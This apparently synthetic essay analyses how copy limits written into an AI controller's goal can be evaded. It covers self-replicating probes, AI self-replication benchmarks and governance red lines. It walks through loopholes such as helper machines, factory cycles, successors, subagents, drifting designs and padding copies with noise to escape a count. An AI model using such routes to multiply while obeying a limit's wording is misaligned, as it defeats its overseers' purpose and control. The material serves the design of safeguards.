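# Copy limits in an AI's goal and the indirect routes around them: helper machines, factories, successors and subagents

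## Copy limits written into a probe's goal

A self-replicating probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that can build copies of itself from raw material it finds at its destination. Its makers launch one, or a few. Each probe travels to another star system, mines asteroids or similar debris, and sends the copies it builds to neighbouring stars, where they do the same. The makers pay for little beyond the first launch. Nobody has built such a machine, but scientists have argued about it for decades, partly because a population that grows this way has no built-in stopping point.

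One safeguard is a copy limit, a rule in the probe's goal that caps how many copies of itself it may make, such as "make no more than ten copies of yourself". The rule covers only what its wording counts as a copy. The probe's controller, the AI that decides what it does, can obey the limit and still multiply by building machines that the wording leaves out.

### The case for the probes and the case against

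According to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, J. D. Bernal proposed a self-reproducing spacecraft in 1929, and the computer scientist Michael Arbib suggested in 1974 that such machines could carry messages between civilisations. Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Berkeley, made the probes famous with *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (1980). He argued that any species able to communicate between the stars would eventually build a universal constructor, which the mathematician John von Neumann had shown to be possible in theory. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?* quotes Tipler's definition of a universal constructor as a machine that can build anything, given raw materials and instructions. Such a machine can also copy itself, and since it works with material that nobody could otherwise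 use, exploration by copying is very cheap.

In *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981), the Catalan translation of his paper, Tipler estimated that a probe with the rockets of the late 1970s would need between 10,000 and 100,000 years to reach a nearby star. Three initial probes would cost about three billion dollars, a tenth of the Apollo programme, and their descendants would cover the Galaxy in about 300 million years. That is short compared with the Galaxy's age, which he put at 11 to 18 billion years. Because no such probes are here, he concluded that nobody else exists to have sent them. The probe's controller has roughly human intelligence. Tipler's plan included a copy number from the start, since the probe begins to explore its star system once it has made the necessary number of copies.

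Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983, in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. According to Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar flight, they thought no one would build the probes because, like viruses, they could multiply unchecked and endanger their makers and every species in their path. A civilisation able to build them would see this and refrain, which would explain the absence of probes even if the Galaxy has intelligent life. The argument depends heavily on the assumed rate of copying. Sagan and Newman chose a far higher rate than Tipler's, and at their rate the probes would by now have used up a noticeable share of the Galaxy's raw materials.

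Tipler worried that a copying error could remove the program that keeps a machine obedient, and he gave three answers. Engineers could integrate that program so tightly with the rest that a copy without it would not work at all. Colonies founded by the probes could destroy any runaway machines. Or the makers could accept a runaway machine as an intelligent being with a right to its freedom. The first two answers deal with broken machines, but not with a controller whose program is intact and which follows its copy limit exactly.

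### A counter in the hardware

One way to cap a population of self-replicating machines is to build the limit into each machine. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, considers the technology too useful to give up and looks for ways to restrain it. A kill switch that works by withholding central supplies cannot stop a probe at another star, so the probe has to carry its own restraint.

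Ellery's model is the telomere, the cap on the end of a chromosome. Telomeres shorten each time a cell divides, and when they get too short the cell stops dividing, in humans after about fifty divisions. Ellery's machine keeps its building instructions in magnetic core memory, an array of tiny magnetised rings that each hold one bit. The array has a tail of blank memory cells, one for each permitted round of replication. The machine begins each round by physically removing a memory cell from its own tail. A separate counter controls how many offspring it makes in that round. The machine assembles blank memory for each offspring, with the tail already shortened, and then copies the instructions across. Parent and offspring now have tails of equal length, so they have the same number of rounds left. Ellery prefers physical removal to a number stored in software because it is more robust.

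If each machine makes r offspring per round and the tail allows i rounds, the final population is

P = (1 + r)^i

If each machine makes two offspring per round, thirteen rounds give about 1.6 million machines. With one offspring, reaching a similar population takes 20 or 21 rounds. Ellery proposes 24 rounds of two offspring to explore the Galaxy and gives a population of 424 billion, but his formula yields about 282 billion. Adding up the populations after every round from 0 to 24 gives the larger figure, but this counts older machines repeatedly.

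The separate offspring counter is the weak part. If a machine makes only one offspring per round, the shortening tail is enough to limit copying, and Ellery considers that version reliable. Two offspring need an extra loop, such as a toggle switch, and if the loop sticks, one machine can keep producing offspring without using up any more of its tail. Ellery compares this to cancer, in which cells rebuild their telomeres and divide indefinitely. As a last defence he proposes a stored computer virus. If the machine starts on a third offspring in one round, the virus cripples it by rewriting the machine's neural networks so that they can only reproduce their own settings.

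Engineers had modelled limits like this much earlier. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes work from 1980 in which each replicator, meaning a machine that can bring about further machines of its own kind, makes a fixed number of replicas for a fixed number of generations. The replicators then stop copying and start useful production. The exact rule matters even in small cases. Starting from one machine, two cycles leave seven machines if each makes two copies and then stops, and nine if the older machines keep copying.

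### A limit in the goal

A copy limit in the goal works through the controller's *objective*, a rule that gives every outcome a score. The controller compares the plans open to it and carries out the one with the highest score. Saying that it "wants" something is shorthand for this. A *penalty* is a term in the objective that lowers the score when something unwelcome happens. The controller may still choose a plan that incurs a penalty if the plan scores well enough in other ways. A *hard constraint* is a condition that a plan must meet, however high its score would otherwise be.

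Take a probe whose makers want it to survey star systems but to make no more than ten copies. The first probe stays where it is and builds, and each machine it builds surveys one system. The makers write this objective:

U = S − λ · max(0, C − 10)

Here S is the number of systems surveyed, C is the number of machines that count as copies, and λ (lambda) is the penalty for each copy above ten. The expression max(0, C − 10) is zero up to ten copies and rises by one with each copy after that. Let λ = 10.

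| Plan | S | C | Score U | With the hard constraint C ≤ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies | 10 | 10 | 10 | Permissible, S = 10 |
| Eleven copies | 11 | 11 | 1 | Not permissible |
| A hundred copies | 100 | 100 | −800 | Not permissible |
| A hundred machines that do not count as copies | 100 | 0 | 100 | Permissible, S = 100 |

As long as the controller can build only copies, the limit works well. The eleventh copy gains one point for the extra system it brings in and loses ten to the penalty, so the controller stops at ten. Any λ above 1 has the same effect. If λ is below 1, the penalty only reduces the gain from each extra copy. At λ = 0.5, a hundred copies would score 55, and the controller would build them all.

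The limit fails in the last row. A hundred machines that do not count as copies leave C at zero, so the penalty is zero however high the makers set λ. The controller can also build ten copies and score 110. Even if each machine completed only half a survey, the hundred machines alone would score 50, compared with 10 for the ten copies.

Replacing the penalty with a hard constraint changes nothing here. The controller maximises S among the plans with C ≤ 10, which still allows a plan with C = 0. The gap between 10 and 100 comes from what C leaves out, and both versions use the same C.

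A penalty and a hard constraint can lead to different choices when the controller is unsure whether its new machines count toward the limit. If it assigns probability p to all hundred of them counting, the expected score of building them is 100 − 900p, which beats the ten copies whenever p is below one in ten. (For other values of λ above 1, the threshold is 1/λ.) A hard constraint that required certainty would forbid building them at any p above zero. A heavier penalty or a strict constraint therefore makes the controller more cautious in doubtful cases, but not where the wording plainly leaves the new machine out of the count.

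### What each kind of limit can hold

The two approaches fail in different ways. Suppose the probe has Ellery's counter but its objective is U = S. Every machine it could build by getting past the counter would add a point, so a capable controller would have a reason to look for a way past. With the penalty in its objective, the same controller would lose nine points on the eleventh copy, so it would have a reason to leave the limit alone, and even to repair a fault that threatened to push C above ten. But if radiation or a copying error corrupts the goal in memory, the limit is lost too. A shortened tail still stops the replication sequence whatever the goal has become, so a careful designer might well want both.

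The counter is also a clumsy way to express "ten copies". The first probe and ten copies make eleven machines, and (1 + r)^i equals eleven only if the first probe makes all ten copies in one round. The tail then has a single cell, so the whole limit depends on the offspring counter, the part Ellery trusts least.

Ellery's limit and the limit written into the goal share a weakness, though, because both respond only to copying. Ellery's machine removes a cell from its tail as the first step of replicating itself, so the tail keeps its length if the machine builds something else.

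The makers could hardly forbid the probe to build anything else, because building other things is most of its work. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) describes the first design for such a probe, which Robert Freitas published in 1980. Its payload was a 450-tonne robotic factory that would grow to full capacity after landing. The design included thirteen kinds of equipment, among them excavators, haulers, chemical processors, assembly robots and repair machines. The probe would need most of these to copy itself, though none of them is a copy of the probe.

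### The indirect routes

A controller that wants a large S and a small C has several ways to get both.

- It can build helper machines, which do the surveying but differ enough from their builder to fall outside the definition of a copy.
- It can build a factory, which is not a copy and whose products are other machines; in a production cycle, several types of machine build one another in a closed loop and all of them multiply.
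- It can build a successor, a machine that takes over the task with a changed design or changed goals, and the limit may lapse or start again from zero.
- It can hand the task to a subagent, another agent that it builds or recruits, and leave the copying to that agent.

These are loopholes because they satisfy the wording of the limit but defeat its purpose. The makers wanted to bound the population, and they used "copies" as a stand-in for it because, in the case they had in mind, the two numbers rise together. An excavator that digs ore for the tenth copy also falls outside the count, but it doesn't defeat the purpose as long as the number of excavators stays bounded too. A hundred near-copies, or a factory that never stops, leave C unchanged while the population grows.

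None of this requires a malfunction or ill will. A controller of human-level intelligence would very likely know that its makers meant to limit the number of machines, since it could infer that from the number ten alone. But the objective gives it no points for acting on that knowledge. Under the makers' formula, the hundred machines score 100, compared with 10 for the obedient ten.

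## What counts as a copy

The number C in the makers' objective depends on what they define as a copy. A definition that is too narrow leaves out machines that enlarge the population the makers wanted to limit. One that is too broad counts things the mission needs, such as an excavator or a backup of the probe's own files. Fixing one fault tends to cause the other, whether a copy means something with the same physical form, design or function as the original, or something made by the same process.

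### Form, design, function and process

The most literal definition of a copy is a machine with the same parts in the same arrangement. Applied strictly, nothing qualifies, because no two machines match atom for atom, and a probe that smelts its metal from a different asteroid has a slightly different alloy. The makers therefore need a tolerance, and the controller can build just outside it. For example, it can build a machine with a casing slightly longer than the tolerance allows, and that machine can build more of its kind. Yet an empty hull that the probe builds for a landing test does count as a copy. The definition also handles software badly. Two probes can match in every visible part while one carries instructions for mapping comets and the other for building probes, and the only physical difference may be how some tiny rings in their memory are magnetised.

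Comparing designs avoids the problems of the alloy and the empty hull. An exact match is easy to check but also easy to evade, since a new serial number makes a new design. The makers would therefore have to count similar designs too, and choose a threshold for similarity. Suppose the probe's design runs to 1,000 pages: 600 for general machinery such as motors and computers, 300 for the survey instruments, and 100 for the program that directs the building of new probes. A surveyor without the building program shares 900 pages with the probe but can never multiply. An excavator that reuses the general machinery shares 600. If the controller designs a machine with no instruments, reworks half of the general machinery, and keeps the building program, that machine can multiply but shares only 400 pages. Any threshold low enough to count it also counts the excavator and the surveyor. Small changes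 can also add up over many generations, so that no single step crosses the threshold but the last machine looks nothing like the first. A page-by-page comparison also misses a design that the controller has merely compressed or encrypted, because the two files have almost nothing in common.

A definition by function counts any machine that can do what the probe does as a copy, whatever its shape or blueprint, so the makers have to list what the probe does. If the list is long (flying, mining, surveying, building, repairing), the controller can get around it by building machines that lack one of these functions, or by dividing the functions between a miner and a builder that multiply only as a pair. A short list, such as "can build a probe when given the instructions", covers every general-purpose assembly robot, including those the probe needs to build its first permitted copy. Function also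 depends on surroundings, since a machine that can reproduce near a metal-rich asteroid may be unable to do so near a ball of ice. No general procedure can determine from a design alone what a machine will eventually build.

A definition by process counts as a copy whatever comes out of the probe's copying routine. Ellery's shortening tail counts copies this way. A round that ends in scrap then uses up part of the allowance, while a perfect duplicate that the probe builds with its ordinary assembly commands uses up none.

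The makers could combine the four criteria by requiring a machine to meet all of them or any one of them. If a machine must meet all four to count as a copy, the controller can avoid the limit by building machines that fail just one. If meeting any one is enough, the test hull, the excavator and the assembly robot all count, and a probe with a limit of ten may use up its allowance on equipment before it builds a successor.

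### Von Neumann's universal constructor

The process definition has a deeper problem, which lies in the universal constructor itself, the machine on which Tipler's argument for the probes rests. Von Neumann's book on it, which Arthur Burks completed and published in 1966, places the machine in a *cellular automaton*. This is an unbounded grid of cells, each in one of a fixed number of states (29 in this case). At every tick each cell changes state according to its own state and those of its neighbours. A machine is a connected region of cells in particular states. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, summarises how the parts fit together:

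1. The constructor A reads a description d_X of some machine X and builds X. In symbols, (A, d_X) → X.
2. If somebody hands A its own description, it builds another A: (A, d_A) → A. The new A has no description to read, so the line ends there.
3. The copier B takes any description and duplicates it without building anything from it: (B, d_X) → d_X.
4. A combined machine D contains both A and B. It has A build X, then has B duplicate d_X, and finally loads the duplicate into X: (D, d_X) → (X, d_X).
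5. D has a description like any other machine, so X can be D: (D, d_D) → (D, d_D).

The copier avoids an infinite regress. If the offspring had to contain a description of everything in it, that description would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. Instead, d_D describes only the machine D, not the tape that carries d_D. D uses the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a pattern to duplicate, so the description doesn't have to include itself.

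In step 5 the four definitions agree, since the new D has the same form, design and function as the old one and comes out of the same process. They disagree once X changes. If D is given the description of a machine consisting of D with an idle strut E bolted on, step 4 produces that larger machine, loaded with its own description. The larger machine contains a working D, so it can repeat the step and build more machines with struts. It differs from its builder in form and design, even though no cell of the original D had to change.

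D also has no copying routine whose uses could be counted. It follows the same steps whether the tape describes a shovel or D itself. Ellery's machine does have such a routine, because its engineer gives it a separate replication sequence. A universal constructor doesn't need one, and a probe that has both can copy itself in two ways.

### Copies as shared information

Doubrovinski asks what distinguishes an object that reproduces itself from one that its surroundings merely copy. His answer applies to cellular automata and uses information and interventions. It is the most careful attempt so far to define a copy without referring to a particular shape or file format.

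The measure of information here is *Kolmogorov complexity*. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x. A million zeros have a very low complexity, and a million coin tosses almost certainly have a high one. The conditional version, K(y | x), is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. If y is a compressed version of x, K(y | x) is tiny. If y is an encrypted version, K(y | x) is at most about the length of the key plus the cipher program. The measure can therefore detect re-encoded copies that a page-by-page comparison would miss. Doubrovinski also argues that the choice of measure is more or less forced. He proves that any notion of "x determines y up to k bits" agrees with K up to logarithmic terms if a finite check can confirm the claim, few bits determine only a few things, and a re-encoding needs no more bits than its own description.

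A region of the grid then counts as a descendant of a parent pattern when three things hold, each up to a tolerance of k bits:

- The parent determines the content of the region.
- The surroundings alone do not account for that content.
- Somebody with only the new region could recover the parent from it.

The region must also be the same size as the parent and have a margin of empty cells around it, so that it is a separate object. A parent *proliferates* if, for every number N, it eventually has at least N separate descendants at once.

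A pattern can multiply without copying itself. In one simple grid, each cell becomes the sum of its four neighbours, using addition in which equal values cancel out. Every starting pattern, even a random one, eventually reappears as four separate copies, and later as sixteen, sixty-four and so on. The pattern does nothing to cause this, because the grid's rule copies any pattern.

To separate the two cases, an experimenter alters part of the parent before the run and checks whether the alteration appears in the offspring. In von Neumann's scheme, a change to the tape reappears because the copier duplicates the tape. Damage to the machine does not, because either the constructor builds a new machine from the intact tape or the damaged parent fails to produce offspring. Doubrovinski calls a region *heritable* if, for at least half of all possible replacement contents, the replacement can be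 identified from the offspring, and *somatic* if, for at least half of them, the offspring carries almost no information about the replacement. The heritable part is the code and the somatic part is the machine. Biologists draw a similar line between the germ cells, whose changes pass to the next generation, and the rest of the body.

On this definition, a self-reproducer is an object that meets four conditions: it proliferates, it divides into a code and a machine in the sense just given, a short program can work out the machine from the code, and the code stops proliferating if the machine is removed.

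### What Doubrovinski proves and what he conjectures

Proofs rule out two cases. The first is an "infection" automaton, in which any cell next to an occupied cell becomes occupied, so a single occupied cell grows into a square of 441 cells after ten ticks. Doubrovinski shows that the number of separate objects can never exceed the number of connected patches at the start, so the square counts as one object, not as an original and 440 copies. The second is the neighbour-sum rule, which fails the last condition because it keeps copying the code after the machine has gone.

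He also proves that no record of what happened can replace the interventions. He compares two systems whose objects each consist of a tape and a machine. In the first, each offspring's machine is built by reading the tape, and in the second it is a duplicate of the parent's machine. If both systems start with a tape and machine that match, their histories are identical at every step. They differ only if someone changes the parent's machine, after which the offspring have the original machine in the first system and the changed machine in the second. An inspector with a complete log of a probe's output who never tampered with a probe could therefore not tell which way it multiplies. This is awkward for any copy limit that defines a copy by how it was produced.

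The definition is meant to include the von Neumann–Burks machine, but that remains a conjecture. Doubrovinski expects that some complete version of the machine satisfies all four conditions, and he lists what would have to be shown. Von Neumann never specified his design down to the last cell in the 29-state grid, and complete versions by others use extended rules. The hardest step would be proving that successive offspring never collide on a flat grid, because a simulation can check only finitely many generations.

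The manuscript, dated November 2026, is a draft with some references still missing. Doubrovinski says that he posed the question and directed the work, and that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proposed and wrote the definitions, propositions and proofs of this part at his request. The proofs of the two exclusions are short enough for a patient reader to follow line by line, so accepting them requires little trust in Doubrovinski or Claude.

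### The definition as a copy limit

The constructor A on its own is not a self-reproducer under this definition. Given its description, it builds another A but does not copy the description, so the new constructor carries no code and the original pair of machine and tape cannot be recovered from it. If the surroundings keep supplying descriptions, the new constructors can keep building, but then the surroundings account for the offspring, and the second requirement for a descendant fails. This is a sensible result for a theory of reproduction, because otherwise any printer that printed a printer would count as alive.

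A copy limit that counted only self-reproducers would not prevent exponential growth. Suppose the first probe builds only constructors without tapes, and radios each one the description whenever it is ready to work. If every constructor builds one more per round, a single constructor becomes 1,024 after ten rounds, and none of them is a self-reproducer because none carries the description. Treating the transmitter and the first constructor as one parent doesn't help, because the pair never produces a second pair, only more constructors.

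Requiring unbounded proliferation causes a similar problem. A probe with Ellery's shortening tail stops copying after its last permitted round, so this definition does not count it as a self-reproducer, even if billions of machines exist by then. Taken literally, the definition excludes every physical machine, because it requires N descendants for every N and a galaxy holds a finite amount of metal.

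The makers could drop that condition and cap the number of descendants at ten. This would work better than comparing files, since compression and encryption would no longer hide a copy. But a descendant must be almost wholly determined by its parent, and a controller can easily prevent this. If each new probe stores a few gigabytes of noise from its own star's radio emission, it contains far more than k bits that its parent did not supply, so it isn't counted. Raising k to allow for the noise fails as well, because once k exceeds the length of the probe's own shortest description, any simple object of the right size, even rubble, meets all three requirements. An inspector can show that two designs share their information by finding a short program that turns one into the other, but failing to find one doesn't show that they are unrelated, because no procedure computes K in general.

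None of this counts against Doubrovinski's definition for its own purpose, which is to credit reproduction to the object that carries it out. But the makers of a probe want to limit the number of machines, whoever or whatever builds them.

### Working definitions for AI systems

For software, the question already has practical answers, because several groups test whether AI systems can replicate and have to decide when a run counts as replication. They test language models acting as agents, which consist of *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, and the ordinary software around them. That software includes the runtime, which performs the model's calculations, and the *harness*, which passes the model its instructions and carries out its commands.

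*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for self-replication, starts from a functional definition used in earlier studies, in which an agent replicates by creating "a separate, running copy with equivalent functionality" on a device it can reach. The paper adds that this ability should persist across different computing environments. The benchmark's tests are looser than this definition. They grade replication from level 0 to level 5, and level 0 only requires the agent to duplicate its own code or program file in the folder where it is working. The copy doesn't have to run. The task for starting a new process accepts either a copy of the agent or any harmless command.

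Two reports from Shanghai define copying by components. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, functional replica of itself by copying its weights, application code and runtime environment onto other machines or clusters without human supervision. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's updated version, published under the same title by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), keeps that wording. Its replication milestone is weaker and requires only one new running instance of the service, in either the existing group of instances or a new one. A further milestone requires a separate group. So an agent can pass the replication milestone by enlarging a service where it already runs.

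*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) defines copying as transferring the prompts, weights and harness, and counts a replica once it answers requests. This definition fits models whose weights are stored on the machine where they run. Commercial models accessed over the internet could not reach their own weights, so in those runs the agent installed the weights of Qwen, a different model. The runs measure whether an agent can set up a working AI on another computer, which matters for safety, but under the paper's definition the agent did not copy itself. A controller running on another model and given the rule "make no more than ten copies of yourself" could therefore install Qwen a thousand times without breaking the rule.

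In Beijing in 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from several countries, proposed a broader rule for governments and developers. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would bar any AI system from being able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The rule covers both "exact copies of itself" and the creation of "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

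Whether a model derived from another counts as a copy depends on how "copy" is defined, as two common methods show. *Fine-tuning* continues training an existing model on new material, which can shift every weight slightly and leave most of the model's abilities in place. *Distillation* trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the old model's outputs, so the new weights need not resemble the old ones.

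| Definition | A fine-tuned version | A distilled version |
|---|---|---|
| Raizada and colleagues: a running copy with equivalent functionality | Counts if it works as well as the original | Counts only if it works as well and "copy" covers a model with new weights |
| The two Shanghai reports: weights, application code and runtime | Does not count if "its weights" means the same numbers | Does not count |
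| Air and colleagues: prompts, weights and harness | Does not count if the weights must be the same | Does not count |
| IDAIS: exact copies, and new systems of similar or greater abilities | Counts, unless the training destroys its abilities | Counts unless it is clearly weaker |

The definitions by component suit an experiment because the experimenters know which weights they put on the first machine, can check that the same ones run on the second, and nobody in the test gains by altering them first. If a limit on copies used the same wording, the controller could work out from it what to alter to get around the limit. Even rounding the weights to fewer digits, which engineers routinely do to save memory, would change almost all of them.

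The Beijing wording closes that gap, but it relies on the word "similar". A hundred distilled models, each slightly too weak to count as similar, could together do more than the original. This is the same loophole as the hundred surveyors that each complete only half a survey. The wording also covers ordinary maintenance. An agent that starts extra instances of itself when a service gets busy, which is the Shanghai researchers' test scenario, would need both approval and assistance from a person. A World Economic Forum article (2025) that refers to the Beijing statement gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line. That wording makes everything depend on permission but leaves unclear what a person would be permitting. The ambiguity would matter in practice because a later IDAIS statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, asks developers to demonstrate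 to their national authorities that their systems will not cross such red lines. Developers can hardly do this without a test for similarity.

### One machine or many

Even with a perfect test of likeness, the makers would still have the problem of counting copies. C is a number of separate things, and a controller can change how many there are without changing what they do.

The infection automaton shows how a system can grow without raising the count of objects. A probe could do the same by building a second set of mining and assembly equipment, then a third and a hundredth, and leaving each attached by a cable. If machines are separate only when nothing connects them, this is still one machine. The same rule would also count two probes as one while they docked to exchange fuel, so C would drop by one until they parted.

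Botanists have the same trouble with plants that spread by runners or shared roots. They call everything that grows from one fertilised egg a *genet*, and each shoot that could live by itself a *ramet*. A strawberry patch may be a single genet with two hundred ramets. The ecologist Daniel Janzen argued in the 1970s that a clone of dandelions is one individual spread over a field, a little like a tree without a trunk. Counting genets may suit someone studying evolution, but it would be useless for a copy limit, because every exact copy of the first probe belongs to the same genet and the count would stay at one however many copies were made.

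Counting ramets is closer to what the makers want. The test is which pieces could keep building if the cable were cut, so it counts the hundred linked sets of equipment as separate copies. But the answer depends on where the cut is made. A machine with a thousand identical modules, any ten of which can build more, contains a hundred viable pieces, although it has never divided and may never divide. A single probe with enough spare equipment to survive losing half of itself would count as two at launch.

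A swarm raises the opposite question, because a hundred separate bodies may act on the decisions of one controller. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats the software version as a legal problem. In its example, set in 2030, an AI agent offers to speed up a slow home internet connection, and the owner accepts. The agent creates seventeen copies of itself, which work with other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the AIs has routed traffic through a defence contractor's network. By then some of the other models involved no longer exist. The legal question is whether the original and its copies are one agent, because they began as identical, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. The paper also cites an existing model, Kimi K2.5, whose developer advertises that it can direct up to a hundred sub-agents.

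A proposal for a new kind of legal entity, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, distinguishes two kinds of AI identity. *Thin* identity ties each action of an AI to a human who can answer for it. *Thick* identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty can fall on the unit that did the harm and deter it. Computer chips, models and running instances don't reliably mark out such units, because a cluster of instances may share one goal or pursue several conflicting ones. Under the proposal, humans own the A-corp and AIs run it. It holds money and computing power, and acts only through a digital certificate. The AIs that control the certificate have a reason to share it only with AIs that pursue the same goals. Badly run A-corps lose their resources and disappear. The proposal predicts that, over time, each surviving A-corp will behave like one agent.

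Counting closely cooperating copies as one agent may be a good way to assign liability. But a copy limit that used this method would count fewer agents the more closely the copies cooperated. A thousand probes with one goal and a common store of resources would count as a single thick agent. Lawyers deciding whom to punish can accept that, but the makers of a probe care about how many machines are digging up the asteroids.

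"No more than ten copies" might mean ten at once or ten ever. If it means ten at once, the controller can dismantle copies that have finished their work and build new ones elsewhere, reaching a great many stars over a few million years. If the limit is ten ever, even a replacement for a copy that a meteorite destroyed counts toward it.

It is also unclear when a copy begins to exist. Suppose the probe fills a hundred crates with the parts of a hundred probes and stops one bolt short of finishing each. On a functional definition none of them counts, since a crate of parts does nothing. If the makers instead count any kit with less than a day of assembly left, the controller can stop two days short. They can't keep moving the threshold back indefinitely, because a heap of ore beside a working constructor is also a kit with more assembly left to do.

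A stored design is the extreme case. In von Neumann's terms, it is the tape d_D without the machine D. Raizada and colleagues would place a duplicate program file on the lowest level of their scale, although it fails their general definition because it isn't running. Doubrovinski's test for descendants could count it, since anyone with the file can recover the original from it, but the condition that the code must not multiply by itself shows that the file is inert. Whether it stays inert depends on its surroundings. On a dead asteroid the file does nothing, but next to a universal constructor, one instruction is enough to turn it into a probe. If the limit counts stored designs, a few prudent backups use up most of the allowance. If it doesn't, the probe can leave a copy of its design at every star it passes, and any constructor already there can build more probes from it.

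## Factories and helper machines that build the replicators

When a controller builds machines that the limit doesn't cover, how much it gains depends on what those machines can build. For example, a probe might build surveyors, which are helper machines with survey instruments but no tools. The limit doesn't restrict how many it builds, but surveyors can't build anything, so their number grows only as fast as the probe builds them. At one a month, there are 120 after ten years and 240 after twenty.

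Suppose the probe builds one factory, which then builds a hundred probes. The factory is not a copy of the probe. The hundred new probes are exact copies, but the factory made them, not the first probe. A limit on how many copies the probe makes would therefore not cover them, but a limit on how many copies exist would.

If each of the hundred probes then builds a factory of its own, the two types form a production cycle. Neither type builds its own kind, yet both multiply a hundredfold each cycle. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* describes a similar cycle that chemists have made from a pair of RNA enzymes, studied by Gerald Joyce and Tracey Lincoln. Each enzyme joins two short strands to make the other, and the pair multiplies as long as someone supplies the four strands.

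### A cycle in numbers

Call the probe A and its helper B. Each A builds three Bs and stops, and each B builds two As and stops. One step is the time a machine needs to build its batch. The production matrix lists what each type builds:

| | Built by one A | Built by one B |
|---|---|---|
| New As | 0 | 2 |
| New Bs | 3 | 0 |

The zeros on the diagonal mean that neither type builds its own. Starting from one A, the cycle runs as follows:

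| Step | New As | New Bs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 18 |
| 4 | 36 | 0 |
| 19 | 0 | 30,233,088 |
| 20 | 60,466,176 | 0 |

The number of As grows sixfold every two steps, so the twentieth step produces 6^10 of them, about 60 million, none of them built by an A. Including the earlier machines, which have stopped building but still exist, there are about 109 million machines, and all of them would have obeyed a copy limit of zero.

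The growth alternates between a factor of three and a factor of two. It is steady if the starting mix of both types keeps its proportions. For example, 1,000 As and 1,225 Bs build 2,450 As and 3,000 Bs in one step, about 2.45 times as many of each. A factor that scales a mix without changing its proportions is an *eigenvalue* of the matrix, and the largest one here is √6 ≈ 2.45.

### The general test

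The same calculation works for any number of machine types. The matrix lists, for each type, how many machines of every type one such machine builds in its working life. If the largest eigenvalue is above 1, the population grows exponentially. If it is below 1, each generation is on average smaller than the last, and building eventually stops.

The test comes from epidemiology. *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0* (Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz, 1990) examines when a disease can invade a population whose members differ in how they catch it and pass it on. One of its examples is a disease that passes between a host and a carrier, as malaria does between people and mosquitoes. People infect only mosquitoes and mosquitoes infect only people, so the matrix has zeros on its diagonal, like the one for A and B.

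Diekmann and colleagues measure spread by taking the m-th root of the growth over m generations and letting m increase without limit. For a finite list of types, the result is the largest eigenvalue of what epidemiologists now call the next-generation matrix. Diekmann and colleagues also considered using the largest number of new cases that one case can cause, which would be three in the cycle above, but rejected it because the other number always applies in the next generation.

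Losses reduce the entries in the matrix. If 40 percent of new machines survive to build, an A yields 1.2 working Bs on average and a B yields 0.8 working As. The product is 0.96 and the eigenvalue is 0.98, so the cycle slowly dies out. At 42 percent survival, it grows. A cycle can fail even when one of its types is very productive. If each A builds a hundred Bs but only one B in two hundred builds a single A, the product is one half.

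The test has an advantage over a copy limit because it depends much less on what people call a new machine. Cushing and Diekmann (2016), in *The many guises of R0 (a didactic note)*, show this with cells that complete their cycle and divide with probability p. If both cells after a division count as new daughters, a new cell has 2p offspring on average. If one of them counts as the mother, a new cell has p/(1 − p). At p = 0.9 the first count gives 1.8 and the second gives 9, but both are above 1, and both equal 1 at p = 0.5. Cushing and Diekmann prove that all valid ways of counting agree on whether the population grows. Makers who can't decide whether a machine that splits in two has produced one copy or two can therefore still find out whether their machines will multiply.

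A count is valid in this sense only if the machines it leaves out can't multiply by themselves. Cushing and Diekmann give the example of a disease in which some carriers have no symptoms. Health officials may prefer to count only people who fall ill, but if each symptomless carrier infects more than one other person before recovering or falling ill, the infection grows among people they never count. Likewise, if the Bs start building Bs, a limit that counts only the As doesn't cover that growth.

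### Indirect copies of oneself

The makers could respond to the cycle by extending the limit so that no machine may bring about more than ten copies of itself, either directly or through the machines it builds. The effect depends on how far along the chain of machines the makers count copies.

They might stop at the next copy, reasoning that later copies are the next machine's responsibility. Epidemiologists use a measure of this kind, the *type reproduction number*. *A Comparative Assessment of Epidemiologically Different Cutaneous Leishmaniasis Outbreaks in Madrid, Spain* explains that it counts the new cases of one type that a case of the same type causes, directly or through cases of other types. For A the number is six, which is less than ten, so every A obeys the extended limit while the number of new As grows sixfold every two steps.

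The limit is more effective if the makers count the whole chain. The first A has six indirect copies after two steps and would have 42 after four, so the cycle has to stop in its second round. This works as long as the later As are copies of the first.

The controller can change the types slightly each round. Suppose the makers count two machines as copies if their frames differ in length by no more than five percent. The first As build Bs, and those Bs build As with frames six percent longer. The Bs change in the same way. Each version is then outside the tolerance for every earlier version, and after ten rounds the frames are about 80 percent longer than at the start. Step 20 still yields 60 million As, all copies of one another. But no machine at any step has a copy of itself among its descendants, so each has made zero indirect copies.

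Alternating between two designs would not work, because the first would return after two rounds. Each new design has to differ from all earlier ones, and a controller with enough possible designs can keep producing new ones for a very long time.

Drift can also mislead someone who applies the eigenvalue test carelessly. If every version has its own row and column, no type ever leads back to itself, so every eigenvalue of the finite matrix is zero. This wrongly suggests that the machines are dying out, when their number rises sixfold every round. The method of Diekmann and colleagues avoids this error if the calculation follows all the versions, because it counts the total after m generations, regardless of type. It gives √6 again.

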